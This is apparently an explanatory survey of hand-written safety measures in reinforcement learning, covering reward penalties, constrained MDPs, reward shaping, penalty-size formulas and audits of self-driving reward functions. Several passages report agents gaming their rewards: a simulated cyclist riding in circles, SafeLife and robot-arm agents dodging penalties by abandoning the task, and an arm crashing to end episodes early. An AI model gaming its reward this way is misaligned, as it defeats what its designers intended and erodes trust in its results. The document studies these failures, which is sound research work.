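# Hand-Written Safety in Reinforcement Learning: Reward Penalties, Constraints and Why They Often Fail to Transfer

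## Rewards, constraints and the claim that hand-written safety does not transfer

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which is everything around it, including the layout, physics, hazards and starting conditions. After each step, the agent receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule (usually a neural network) for choosing its next action, to increase the total reward. Engineers use this method to train simulated and real robots to walk, grasp objects and cross cluttered rooms.

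A robot that learns by trial and error can break things, so engineers often add safety measures by hand. They subtract points for a collision, cap the force of a motor or fence off part of the workspace. They usually design these measures for one machine in one setting. Some researchers argue that the measures stop working when the robot moves to another building or the software moves to another robot, and that machines should learn what is dangerous the same way they learn everything else. Whether they are right depends on what the engineer wrote and what changed afterwards.

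### A robot as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning explains it, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, with a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. The robot's state is the charge of its battery, high or low. Its actions are to search for cans or to wait for someone to bring one, and on a low charge it can also go and recharge. A set of worked solutions to the chapter's exercises, also titled *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, lists every step that can occur:

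| Charge | Action | Next charge | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | $r_{search}$ | $\alpha$ |
| high | search | low | $r_{search}$ | $1-\alpha$ |
| high | wait | high | $r_{wait}$ | 1 |
| low | search | low | $r_{search}$ | $\beta$ |
| low | search | high | −3 | $1-\beta$ |
| low | wait | low | $r_{wait}$ | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 0 | 1 |

The last column gives the transition probabilities, which are the chances that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. They depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" means here. The row with a reward of −3 describes an accident in which the battery goes flat during a search and someone has to carry the robot to its charger.

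One policy is to search on a high charge and recharge on a low one. We compare policies by adding up their rewards over time, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a can collected ten steps from now counts for about a third of a can collected now. The best policy has the highest expected total. A reinforcement learner does not start with the table, so it has to run its battery flat a few times to learn whether searching on a low charge is worth the risk.

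Models of real robots are much larger. In Sutton and Barto's chapter, states can be anything from raw sensor readings to symbolic descriptions of the objects in a room, and actions can be anything from motor voltages to high-level decisions. The choice of states matters for safety because a rule written in terms of states and actions can refer only to what the states record. If the can-collecting robot's state records only its charge, no penalty can keep it away from the stairs.

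### Two places to write safety

The −3 is a penalty, a negative term inside the reward function. The engineer picks its size, and training trades it off against the other rewards and penalties. OpenAI's 2019 post introducing its Safety Gym test environments illustrates the weakness of this approach with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable despite the fine, and a fine that stays fixed throughout training won't stop it.

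The other place is beside the reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, which Altman set out in 1999, the engineer writes a second function, the cost $c$, which measures only danger, and a limit $d$. In the definition that *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives, the expected discounted total of the cost must not exceed $d$. The whole problem is then

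$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. For the car, the engineer chooses an acceptable collision rate at the start and the fine moves during training until the car meets it, as OpenAI explained in a passage that VentureBeat (2019) quoted. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* has a robot version: to make the motors last longer, keep the average torque (turning force) at or below a set value. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the constrained form as the prevalent one in recent work on safe reinforcement learning, and new training methods such as *SGPC* (2026) still start from it.

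Penalties and constraints are closer than they look. The usual way to solve the constrained problem, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also sets out, is to turn it into

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected totals of reward and cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ is a price per unit of cost. While the policy's cost is above $d$ the price rises, and once the cost drops below $d$ the price can fall again. So a constraint is in effect a penalty whose size the algorithm finds. The engineer no longer has to guess how many trips a collision is worth, but still writes by hand what counts as a collision and how many are acceptable.

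The limit also applies only to the average over the runs that one policy produces in one environment, so a policy can meet it and still crash sometimes. If the transition probabilities change after training, a policy that met the limit may no longer do so.

### What can change, and what can fail

Five kinds of change can come between training and use. Each alters a different part of the model.

| Change | What it alters in the model | For the can-collecting robot |
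|---|---|---|
| Layout | which states the robot meets, and where it starts | the same office with the desks moved |
| Physics | the transition probabilities | an old battery, a slippery floor |
| Task | the reward function | delivering post instead of collecting cans |
| Embodiment (the robot's body) | states, actions and transition probabilities together | a heavier robot with an arm |
| Kind of hazard | what the penalty or cost ought to cover | a staircase, when only flat batteries lose points |

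When people report that safety "did not transfer" after such a change, they may mean any of three things.

Sometimes the specification, the engineer's statement of what counts as unsafe, no longer covers the danger. This happens with the staircase, and with a limit on a wrist joint when the new robot has no wrist.

Sometimes a learned policy violates a specification that is still correct. Suppose the engineer assigns a cost of 1 to each flat battery and sets the limit $d = 0.5$, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.8$. If a low battery lasts through a search nine times in ten ($\beta = 0.9$), a robot that always searches, starting on a high charge, has an expected cost of 0.49 and just meets the limit. If the battery ages until $\beta$ is 0.6, the same policy has an expected cost of 1.13, more than twice the limit. The policy then needs retraining, but the rule can stay the same because a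 flat battery is as undesirable as before.

The third possibility is that the rule has the right form but the wrong numbers. The robot with the aged battery shows this if we replace the constraint with the original penalty of 3 and give no reward for waiting. When a successful search earns 1 point, the best policy on a low charge is to recharge. In an office so full of cans that a search earns more than about 8.4 points, the best policy is to keep searching and risk a flat battery. The engineer was right to penalize running flat, but a penalty of 3 points is now too small. A torque limit has the same problem on a robot with bigger motors.

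These failures need different fixes, and a claim about "hand-written safety" can be true of one and false of another. Learning the specification from data might help if the hand-written one misses a hazard or uses a badly chosen number, but it does little if the policy breaks a correct rule. A learned specification can also fail to transfer, because its training data come from the old environment.

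### The claim and its sources

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) argued directly that hand-written safety does not transfer. They wrote that an engineer can shape the reward by hand or impose constraints on the policy, but that the successes of machine learning elsewhere are a reason to avoid manual engineering, because manual approaches "will not generalize to new environments or robots". They then asked, "why should we make an exception with safety?" They proposed instead a safety critic, a network that learns from past failures to predict which actions lead to new ones. They tested it on changed tasks and changed physics, but not on a different robot.

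The argument, by analogy, is that hand-engineering in general transfers badly, so safety rules, which are a kind of hand-engineering, should too. This requires evidence that hand-engineering transfers badly and a reason to think that a safety rule behaves like, for example, a hand-designed vision system. Srinivasan and colleagues give one reference for the failure to generalise, which is to a dataset.

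In *RoboNet*, Dasari, Ebert and colleagues (2019) pooled about 162,000 recorded movements (nearly 15 million video frames) from seven kinds of robot at four institutions. They used these mainly to train models that predict what the camera will see after a given action. A planner then picks the actions predicted to move an object to a chosen spot. They also tested how well the models worked with new camera angles, grippers and robots.

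Varied data helped. A model trained on 90 camera angles left objects an average of 16.2 cm from the goal when tested from an unfamiliar angle, compared with 23.2 cm for a model trained on a single angle. For a new robot arm, Dasari and colleagues trained a model on the other robots first and then on 300 to 400 movements of the new one. This gave a success rate of 40% on both a Kuka arm and a Franka arm. Models trained only on the new arm's movements did worse. On the Kuka, they succeeded 10% of the time with 400 movements and 30% with 1,800. On the Franka, they succeeded 20% of the time with 400 movements and 35% with 8,000.

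None of these experiments tests a hand-written safety rule. They compare learned models with one another and score them by how close the object, or the gripper in one simple reaching test, came to its goal. Nobody counted collisions or damage. The experiments also include no hand-written controller, so they do not directly show that manual engineering transfers worse than learning. They support the more general point that learned models do better in new settings when their training data are varied, but with limits. Dasari and colleagues write that a model cannot cope with an entirely new arm without some data from it. More variety could also hurt. On a Baxter robot, training first on all the other robots gave 58%, while training first on only the Sawyer, which looks more like the Baxter, gave 83%.

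The dataset does include a hand-written safety rule, described in an appendix on data collection. Whoever sets up a robot must specify a region of space that its gripper may never leave. This is stricter than a limit on an average, as in a constrained Markov decision process, because it holds at every step. It also offers limited, mixed evidence on whether hand-written safety transfers. The numbers did not transfer, because every robot needed its own, but the same form of rule was used on very different arms. Dasari and colleagues say that their control scheme as a whole, in which the arm stops after each movement, extends easily to new robots, though it somewhat limits what the robots can do.

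Srinivasan and colleagues cite a different work for hand-written constraints, *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016). Levine and colleagues trained a network on more than 800,000 grasp attempts to predict whether a gripper movement would end in a successful grasp. The robot considers a batch of candidate movements and favours those with the best predictions. The engineer can therefore exclude any candidate that leaves the workspace or exceeds a joint limit, and Levine and colleagues mention this as a convenience of the method. They did not test whether such limits carry over to other robots.

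Levine and colleagues compared learning with hand-engineering, but for skill, not safety. Over 100 attempts at picking objects out of a bin, their method failed 20% of the time and a hand-designed grasping system failed 35% of the time. The hand-designed system was at a disadvantage because its depth camera sat about a metre from the table, where small flat objects were hard to make out. Many practical systems mount the camera on the wrist. The only explicit warning about transfer in the work concerns the learned part. Levine and colleagues expected that their method "would not readily generalize" to robots that differ substantially from those in training, or to places such as shelves, and they proposed more varied training to address this. The network would have to train on new grasps to work with a new arm, whereas an engineer can look up the arm's joint limits in its manual.

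So neither reference tests the claim, which may still be true. A fair test would keep the written rule fixed, change one thing about the environment or the robot, and count failures for both the old policy and a policy retrained under the same rule. If only the old policy fails, the rule transferred but the learned policy did not. If the retrained policy also fails, the most likely causes are the rule and its numerical values.

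## A penalty for unsafe states and why its size depends on the environment

A penalty that works in one office can be too small in another, as in the example of the can-collecting robot. In a toy world with a single hazard, we can calculate by hand exactly how the right penalty size depends on the environment.

### The lava crossing

A robot has to reach a door on the far side of a strip of lava. It can cross directly, which takes 5 steps and ends in the lava with probability $p$, or it can walk around, which takes 15 steps and carries no risk. Each step costs 1 point and a fall costs $C$. To keep the sums short, suppose that a fall can happen only on the last step and that later points count as much as earlier ones. Crossing then costs $5 + pC$ on average and the detour always costs 15, so the best policy is to take the detour when

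$$5 + pC > 15, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad C > \frac{10}{p}.$$

With $p = 0.1$, any penalty above 100 keeps the robot off the crossing. An engineer who wants a margin might choose 200. Here is how a penalty of 200 works in two other environments.

| World | Chance of a fall | Detour | Penalty needed | Cost of crossing at $C = 200$ | Best route at $C = 200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 0.1 | 15 steps | over 100 | 25 | detour |
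| A less slippery floor | 0.01 | 15 steps | over 1,000 | 7 | crossing |
| A longer way round | 0.1 | 50 steps | over 450 | 25 | crossing |

The penalty works only in the environment the engineer chose it for. A safer floor needs a larger penalty, because rare falls add little to the average. In the third environment, only the length of the detour has changed and the lava is as dangerous as before, but the robot now falls in one run out of ten.

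Changes to the task have the same effect. If each step deducts 3 points because the robot has become more expensive to run, the original threshold rises from 100 to 300. If instead the detour also ends in the lava with probability $q$, the threshold becomes $10/(p-q)$, which is 500 when $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.08$. If the two routes are equally dangerous, no penalty will make the robot prefer the long one.

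Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the penalty of 200 represented. Suppose it was the real harm of a fall, such as the price of a new robot, measured in the same units as the steps. Then crossing the less slippery floor is the right decision, because it loses 7 on average, while the detour loses 15. The reward function has transferred well, and the robot behaves differently because the floor has changed.

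But suppose the engineer instead raised $C$ until the robot stopped crossing. Then the 200 was a setting that depended on $p$ and the length of the detour, not an estimate of harm, and it has no meaning once either changes. Both engineers wrote the same line of code, so nobody can tell from the reward function alone which of them has a problem.

### Shaping rewards and the bicycle that went in circles

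Penalties are one form of reward shaping, in which an engineer adds terms to a reward function to steer what the agent learns. These terms can cause unintended behaviour even when the environment stays the same. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to balance on a bicycle and steer it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it gained reward during the half of each lap when it approached the goal and lost none during the other half, which yielded more reward overall than reaching the goal.

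A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this sort to the form of the added reward and described a form that avoids them. The engineer first chooses a potential $\Phi$, which is any function that gives each state a number. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

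where $\gamma$ is the discount. For the bicycle, $\Phi$ could be minus the distance to the goal. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), riding 10 metres closer earns 10 points, riding 10 metres back loses them, and a full circle earns nothing.

Adding up the extra reward over a whole run shows why this is harmless:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

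Each state after the first contributes its potential twice, with a plus sign on arrival and a minus sign on departure, and the two cancel. (With no discounting, the run must also end in a state of potential zero.) Only the potential of the starting state $s_0$ is left. Every policy starts there, so all their totals shift by the same amount and the best policy remains the best. The sum does not involve the transition probabilities, so the result holds whether the floor is slippery or dry.

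Potential-based shaping cannot work as a safety penalty, though it would appeal to an engineer worried about transfer. Suppose the potential $\Phi$ is −200 in the lava and 0 everywhere else, with no discounting. The robot loses 200 points when it falls in, but gets them back when the run ends and it passes to a final state with potential 0. So if crossing the lava was the best policy before shaping, it still is.

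Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward not of this form can change which policy is best under some transition probabilities. In a single known environment, other additions can also leave the best policy unchanged, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all of them. For example, a lava penalty of 50 does not change the best policy in the original world. A penalty meant to replace an unsafe best policy with a safe one cannot have the form that always preserves the best policy, so its effect depends on the environment.

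Potential-based shaping can still affect an agent's behavior during learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping leads to the same updates as giving the learner different initial estimates of how good each action is. A low initial estimate for actions near the lava might well prevent some of the robot's early falls. With enough experience, though, the learner corrects its initial estimates, and it will end up crossing if crossing scores better.

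### How large is large enough?

If the right penalty depends on the environment, perhaps an algorithm could calculate it from the environment. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a sufficient size for worlds without chance, where an action in a given state always has the same result. Their example is a car approaching a pedestrian. Some states are not yet accidents but are already hopeless, because the car is going too fast to stop in time. Let $H$ be the largest number of steps that can pass between entering such a state and the accident. If an agent that has had an accident stays in the unsafe state and loses $C$ points at every step from then on, its best policy never enters a hopeless state provided that

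$$C > \frac{r_{max} - r_{min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{max},$$

where $r_{min}$ and $r_{max}$ are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards per step. The proof compares extremes. The reckless driver collects the highest reward for $H$ steps and then pays $C$ forever, while the careful driver collects the lowest reward forever. $C$ must be large enough that the careful driver still comes out ahead.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a car that needs at most 10 steps to stop on a dry road requires a penalty of about 0.11 per step, or a discounted total of about 10.6. On an icy road where stopping takes 50 steps, the total rises to about 65. A penalty calculated for the dry road is therefore not guaranteed to be large enough on the icy one, even though the engineer defines an accident the same way on both.

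In the algorithm that Thomas and colleagues built on this result, the agent learns a model of how the world responds to its actions and updates $C$ from the rewards it has seen. They still chose how far to look ahead by hand, using 10 steps throughout. On four simulated walking and running robots, the algorithm performed about as well as several competing methods, with far fewer safety violations. They trained it from scratch on each robot.

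Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, took on worlds with chance in them. They looked for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible, whatever the task rewards happen to be within a given range. They called it the Minmax penalty, and their formula for the reward on entering an unsafe state is

$$\bar{R} = \min\Big\{R_{min},\ (R_{min} - R_{max})\,\frac{D}{\kappa}\Big\}.$$

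$R_{min}$ and $R_{max}$ are the lowest and highest task rewards. The diameter $D$ is the longest average time any policy takes to finish a run from the worst starting point, ignoring policies that never finish. The controllability $\kappa$ measures how much the agent's choices matter. Any two policies have a state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and $\kappa$ is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies.

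In the lava world, if the only policies are the two routes, $D$ is 15 and $\kappa$ is 0.1. With step rewards between −1 and 0, the formula gives a penalty of 150. This is larger than the 100 found earlier because it has to work for every task with rewards in that range, including one in which the steps of the crossing have a reward of 0. The formula gives 1,500 on the less slippery floor and 500 with the 50-step detour.

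This formula can give a larger penalty than is needed, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues first presented it as exact, meaning that any smaller penalty would leave the best policy unsafe. In their own four-state example, one action leads to the goal in two steps and the other leads to the unsafe state in one. With probability $p$, each first move has the other's effect, and the second step towards the goal also fails with probability $p$. When $p$ is 0, the threshold is 2, as the formula predicts. When $p$ is 0.25, the formula gives 4, but comparing the totals for the two actions shows that a penalty of 3 is enough. In a poster version of *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) claimed only that diameter and controllability bound the penalty. They added that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in large environments.

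In practice they use a shortcut based on the value function, an estimate of the total reward still to come from each state, which most reinforcement learners already maintain. The algorithm records the highest and lowest values it has seen, and whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with the lowest value minus the highest. This leaves out $\kappa$, which is 1 only in an environment without randomness. In a noisier environment, each accident lowers the lowest estimate further, so the next penalty is larger. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, kept this rule and pointed out that it adds no settings to tune.

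The 2023 experiments began with a grid that contained a goal, a wall and a patch of lava. A random action replaced the agent's own with a set probability, called the slip probability. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones produced agents that fell into the lava and large ones slowed training. The learned penalty balanced safety and training speed well. It also grew as they raised the slip probability from 0 to 0.5. Failures became more frequent too, because the agent started next to the lava and no policy could rule out a slip.

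The next experiments used OpenAI's Safety Gym, with one navigation task changed so that touching a hazard ended the run with a reward of −1. A standard learner given that penalty and two constrained learners with a cost limit of zero all kept a fairly high failure rate, because they had learned to rush to the goal and risk a collision. The learner with the Minmax penalty failed far less often but also collected less reward. The comparison would be more convincing if it had included a carefully tuned fixed penalty, since −1 was easy to beat. The theory covers only hazards that end the run, and in another version of the task where they did not, the Minmax learner struggled to earn reward while avoiding them.

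These results support only the narrow claim that an agent can learn the size of the penalty. A person still marks which states are unsafe, and a hazard that nobody marked gets no penalty. The procedure for finding the penalty's size transfers between environments, but nothing learned in one environment carries over to another, since each agent started from scratch and had its own accidents.

The method also makes the penalty mean that any reduction in risk is worth any delay, which will not suit every hazard. A Minmax agent would take the detour on the less slippery floor even if a fall warranted a penalty of only 200. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their agents very risk-averse, and that breaking a vase should not count the same as hitting a baby. They suggest weighting the penalty by severity, which would again require someone to choose the weights.

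### Sweeping the penalty in SafeLife

The calculations so far assume that training finds the best policy for the given reward. The results are messier in SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent has a job to do on the grid and loses points, in proportion to a coefficient $\lambda$, for disturbing patterns unrelated to that job. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, from Weights & Biases, reports the results of training agents at many values of $\lambda$ on three kinds of job.

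In the first task, agents had to create new patterns in marked squares, with fragile patterns in the way. Agents could earn moderately high rewards or cause few side effects, but not both. On a combined score that weighted side effects heavily, every agent in the sweep scored below zero, worse than an agent that does nothing.

Removing patterns was easier, and most agents scored well. Below about $\lambda = 0.35$, the exact value made little difference. Above it, the agents' performance collapsed, and side effects fell to almost nothing only afterward, because the agents had stopped doing the task. No value of $\lambda$ produced an agent that performed well with almost no side effects.

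The lava world can produce the same jump if the robot is allowed to give up. Suppose giving up loses 30 points, crossing is fatal with probability 0.1 and the detour is fatal with probability 0.08. With a penalty of $C$, crossing loses $5 + 0.1C$ points on average and the detour loses $15 + 0.08C$. The robot does best to cross if the penalty is below 250 and to stay where it is if the penalty is above 250. The detour is never the best choice. If the detour's risk drops to 0.01, any penalty between about 111 and 1,500 makes the robot take it. So a change in the environment can change which penalties make the robot take the detour, or leave none that do.

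In the third task, the agents had to reach an exit by going through either a region of fragile green patterns or one of yellow patterns that random regrowth soon repaired. A larger $\lambda$ reduced the damage, but it remained substantial, and the agents did not reliably choose the yellow region at any setting. A less harmful policy was apparently available and training did not find it, which suggests a problem with learning as well as with the size of the penalty. Weights & Biases published the sweeps as an informal write-up with little detail on individual runs, so the exact figure of 0.35 is less reliable than the overall pattern. Since the authors retrained the agents at every setting, a policy carried over from another environment cannot explain the failures.

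### Penalties based on distance

Engineers still set penalties by hand for robot arms, but many now charge the robot for coming close to an obstacle as well as for hitting it. Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, started from a human demonstration of a movement and trained a policy to adjust it as objects moved. At each step they took sample points $x_i$ on the tool at the end of the arm, measured the distance $d(x_i)$ from each to the nearest obstacle, and added the penalty

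$$r_{sd} = -\beta \sum_i \frac{\mathbf{1}[\,d(x_i) < d_{min}\,]}{d(x_i) + \epsilon}.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when a point is inside the safety margin $d_{min}$ and 0 otherwise. Inside the margin, the penalty grows steeply as the point nears an obstacle, so a point 1 cm away is penalized about ten times as much as a point 10 cm away. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero at contact, and $\beta$ sets the overall scale. Haque and colleagues chose $d_{min}$ and $\beta$ by hand and do not report their values. A second term, with a weight of 0.2, rewards adjustments that move the arm away from obstacles.

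The penalty formula transfers well. It has no terms for specific joints or motors, and its distances come from a map that the system updates as obstacles move, so nobody has to rewrite it when a box appears in a new place. The values of the margin and $\beta$ transfer less well. A margin that suits an open table may cover all of a narrow gap. Whether the arm then goes through depends on the size of $\beta$ relative to the reward for finishing the task, just as the effect of $C$ depended on how much reward a detour would lose.

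Haque and colleagues tested the method on a UR5e arm. In simulation, the arm pushed a moving cube past an obstacle or lifted one of two bars off a moving conveyor, with 100 runs of each task. They then ran the policy for the bars on a real arm 10 times. These are the shares of runs with a collision:

| Method | Cube, simulated | Bars, simulated | Bars, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their earlier method | 68% | 54% | 70% |
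| New method without the distance terms | 12% | 7% | 30% |
| Full new method | 5% | 1% | 10% |

Removing the distance terms raised collisions in every test, which is fair evidence that they help. Haque and colleagues kept the other settings they list fixed across both tasks, so at least some hand-picked values carried over to a different task on the same robot. The real-world collision rate of 10% represents one collision in ten runs, which is too few runs to show whether moving from simulation to hardware made the arm less safe. A rival method collided in only 3% of the simulated cube runs but completed the task in only 5% of them. Haque and colleagues attribute this to a policy that avoided collision penalties by staying away from the task, much as the SafeLife agents did.

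Other details of a reward function can matter as much as the size of the penalty. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trains a simulated arm to reach a goal among pillars. Its reward includes a term for proximity to the pillars, a fixed penalty per step and a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside a pillar. The proximity term subtracts the potential field's value at every step and never adds it back, so it can change which path is best, as intended. This makes it different from the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, despite the similar name. Like the bicycle's reward, this one gives a bonus for moving closer to the goal with no matching penalty for moving away. But it also penalizes the arm's distance from the goal at every step, which discourages circling.

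In preliminary runs, hitting a pillar ended the episode, and the policy trained without the proximity term then collided every time, probably because crashing let the arm avoid the penalties for the steps it would otherwise have taken. The researchers instead let the arm pass through the pillars and penalized it 0.2 for each step inside. The total penalty for a collision therefore depends on the arm's speed. An arm that passes through a pillar in two steps receives a penalty of 0.4, while a slower one that needs ten steps receives a penalty of 2. On a faster robot, the same reward function would penalize each collision less.

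Haque and colleagues say plainly that their distance terms "do not provide formal safety guarantees". They plan to look next at constrained reinforcement learning.

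## Reward functions for self-driving cars

Researchers who train self-driving cars by reinforcement learning usually combine a collision penalty with rewards for speed, progress and lane position, and choose the size of each by hand. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) audited 19 of these reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They collected every paper on the subject that they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues, which gave them 13 reward functions, and added six from venues devoted to driving. They examined ten of the 19 closely and wrote to the designers to fill gaps in the published descriptions.

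The audit used eight checks:

| Check | A reward function fails if | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | it rewards a way of driving, such as keeping to the lane centre, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 |
| Preference | a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores higher than staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| Risk | driving scores higher than staying parked even with far more collisions than people accept | 9 of 9 |
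| Loopholes | trained cars gain reward by behaving badly | one mild case |
| Missing outcomes | it leaves out something that matters, such as passenger comfort | 10 of 10 |
| Redundancy | two terms measure the same outcome | no count |
| Trial and error | the designers adjusted it until the trained car behaved well | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Description | the paper omits details such as the discount or what ends a run | 9 of 10 |

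The preference and risk checks cover nine functions because the tenth came from a task in which collisions were impossible. One of the nine came from a racing game, for which road safety standards are inappropriate. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) added the count of missing outcomes in the journal version of the audit, *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, and called the counting highly subjective. They treat the last three checks only as warnings.

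### From weights to a collision rate

The risk check converts a reward function's weights into a number of kilometres per collision. It compares the total rewards $G$ of three trips: one that succeeds, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car never moves. If a share $p$ of drives succeed and the rest end in a crash, driving and staying parked score the same when

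$$p\,G_{success} + (1-p)\,G_{crash} = G_{parked}.$$

Isele and colleagues published a simple reward function in 2018 for crossing an intersection. The car gains 1 point for reaching the other side, loses 10 for a collision and loses 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assumed a path of 20 metres that takes 4 seconds. A run lasts at most 20 seconds, so the totals are:

| Trip | Calculation | Total |
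|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |
| Parked | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |

This gives $p = 9.1/10.9 \approx 0.835$, or about five successful crossings for every crash. Adding half a crossing for the trip that ends in the crash brings the average distance between crashes to 0.11 km. Under this reward function, a car that crashes every 120 metres earns more reward by driving than by staying parked.

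The strictest function in the audit came from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, whose collision penalty grows with the square of the car's speed. Its break-even point is 1.02 km per collision. (The 2021 appendix prints a crash total of −515.71, but the formula and the final answer both require about −2,342.) Knox and colleagues compared that distance with a rough estimate for American drivers aged 16 and 17 who are over the legal alcohol limit. Even this function would favour driving with 2,000 times as many collisions per kilometre as those teenagers have.

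That puts the drunk teenager at around 2,000 km per collision. To set an equally strict standard, Isele's function would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 points instead of 10. The comparison is crude, because the human figures cover all kinds of road and count only the collisions that police recorded, while the 20 metres here are all within an intersection. A fairer comparison would probably still show a very large gap.

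As with the lava penalty, the result depends on the environment. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds instead of 20 at intersections where something blocks the view. A car that stays parked for the full 60 seconds loses 3 points, and if a successful crossing still takes 4 seconds, the break-even distance falls to 47 metres. With the same weights, the car can therefore collide more than twice as often at these intersections before driving scores worse than staying parked.

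Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties low, because a car crashes often early in training and a heavy penalty may make it abandon the task, as the SafeLife agents did. *DriveMind* (2025) reports this outcome for baselines that received penalties but no reward for driving, whose speed fell to nearly zero. Knox and colleagues object to leaving the penalty low throughout training. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

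### How sensible terms reward unsafe driving

Seven of the nine functions give a higher total to a trip that ends in a crash than to staying parked, mostly because the car collects rewards before it crashes. In a function that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka published in 2019 for driving around a roundabout, the car receives up to 5 points every tenth of a second for its speed. A collision subtracts 10 points, which the car can regain in a fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues put the total at 601.5 for a trip that ends in a crash halfway and −50 for a parked car.

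The −50 comes from a penalty of 0.1 per step, meant to encourage the car to reach its goal quickly. If something blocks the road permanently, the car loses 1 point per second while it waits, so it loses fewer points by hitting the obstacle than by waiting for more than 10 seconds. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes the same problem with rewards for progress in general.

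Terms for lane position can also work against safety. A small penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. The reward function of CIRL, a 2018 driving system, has a more serious conflict. It deducts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and, in Knox and colleagues' calculation, 100 points for every time step of a tenth of a second in the oncoming lane. If a car travelling at 60 km/h can avoid a pedestrian only by spending two seconds in that lane, the swerve loses 878 points under the discount of 0.9 per step used in CIRL's training. A collision would end the run and forfeit the future speed reward of 60 points per step, but the discount makes that reward worth at most 600 points. Avoiding the pedestrian therefore totals −278 at best, which is worse than the −100 for hitting the pedestrian.

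Speed and lane position usually go along with good driving, but they are not what anyone wants from a trip. Knox and colleagues contrast them with real outcomes such as fuel cost. A correctly weighted fuel term might also discourage a burst of acceleration, but the penalty for a collision would be so much larger that the fuel term would hardly affect safety. A term for lane position has no correct weight in this sense, because it does not measure a benefit or a harm. Of the papers examined closely, eight used shaping, and none of those discussed a guarantee such as the one for potential-based shaping.

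### Tuning by trial and error

Designers who adjust reward weights until a car drives well may be fitting them to one training set-up. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this with 30 people from four American universities. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course on it, and 17 were doctoral students. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another.

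The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of one point for each step without hunger would have been enough for any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants shaped the reward.

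Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each participant's final reward function in every layout. Because these policies were optimal, any failure came from the reward function, not the learning algorithm. Of the 30 functions, 25 led to the intended behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

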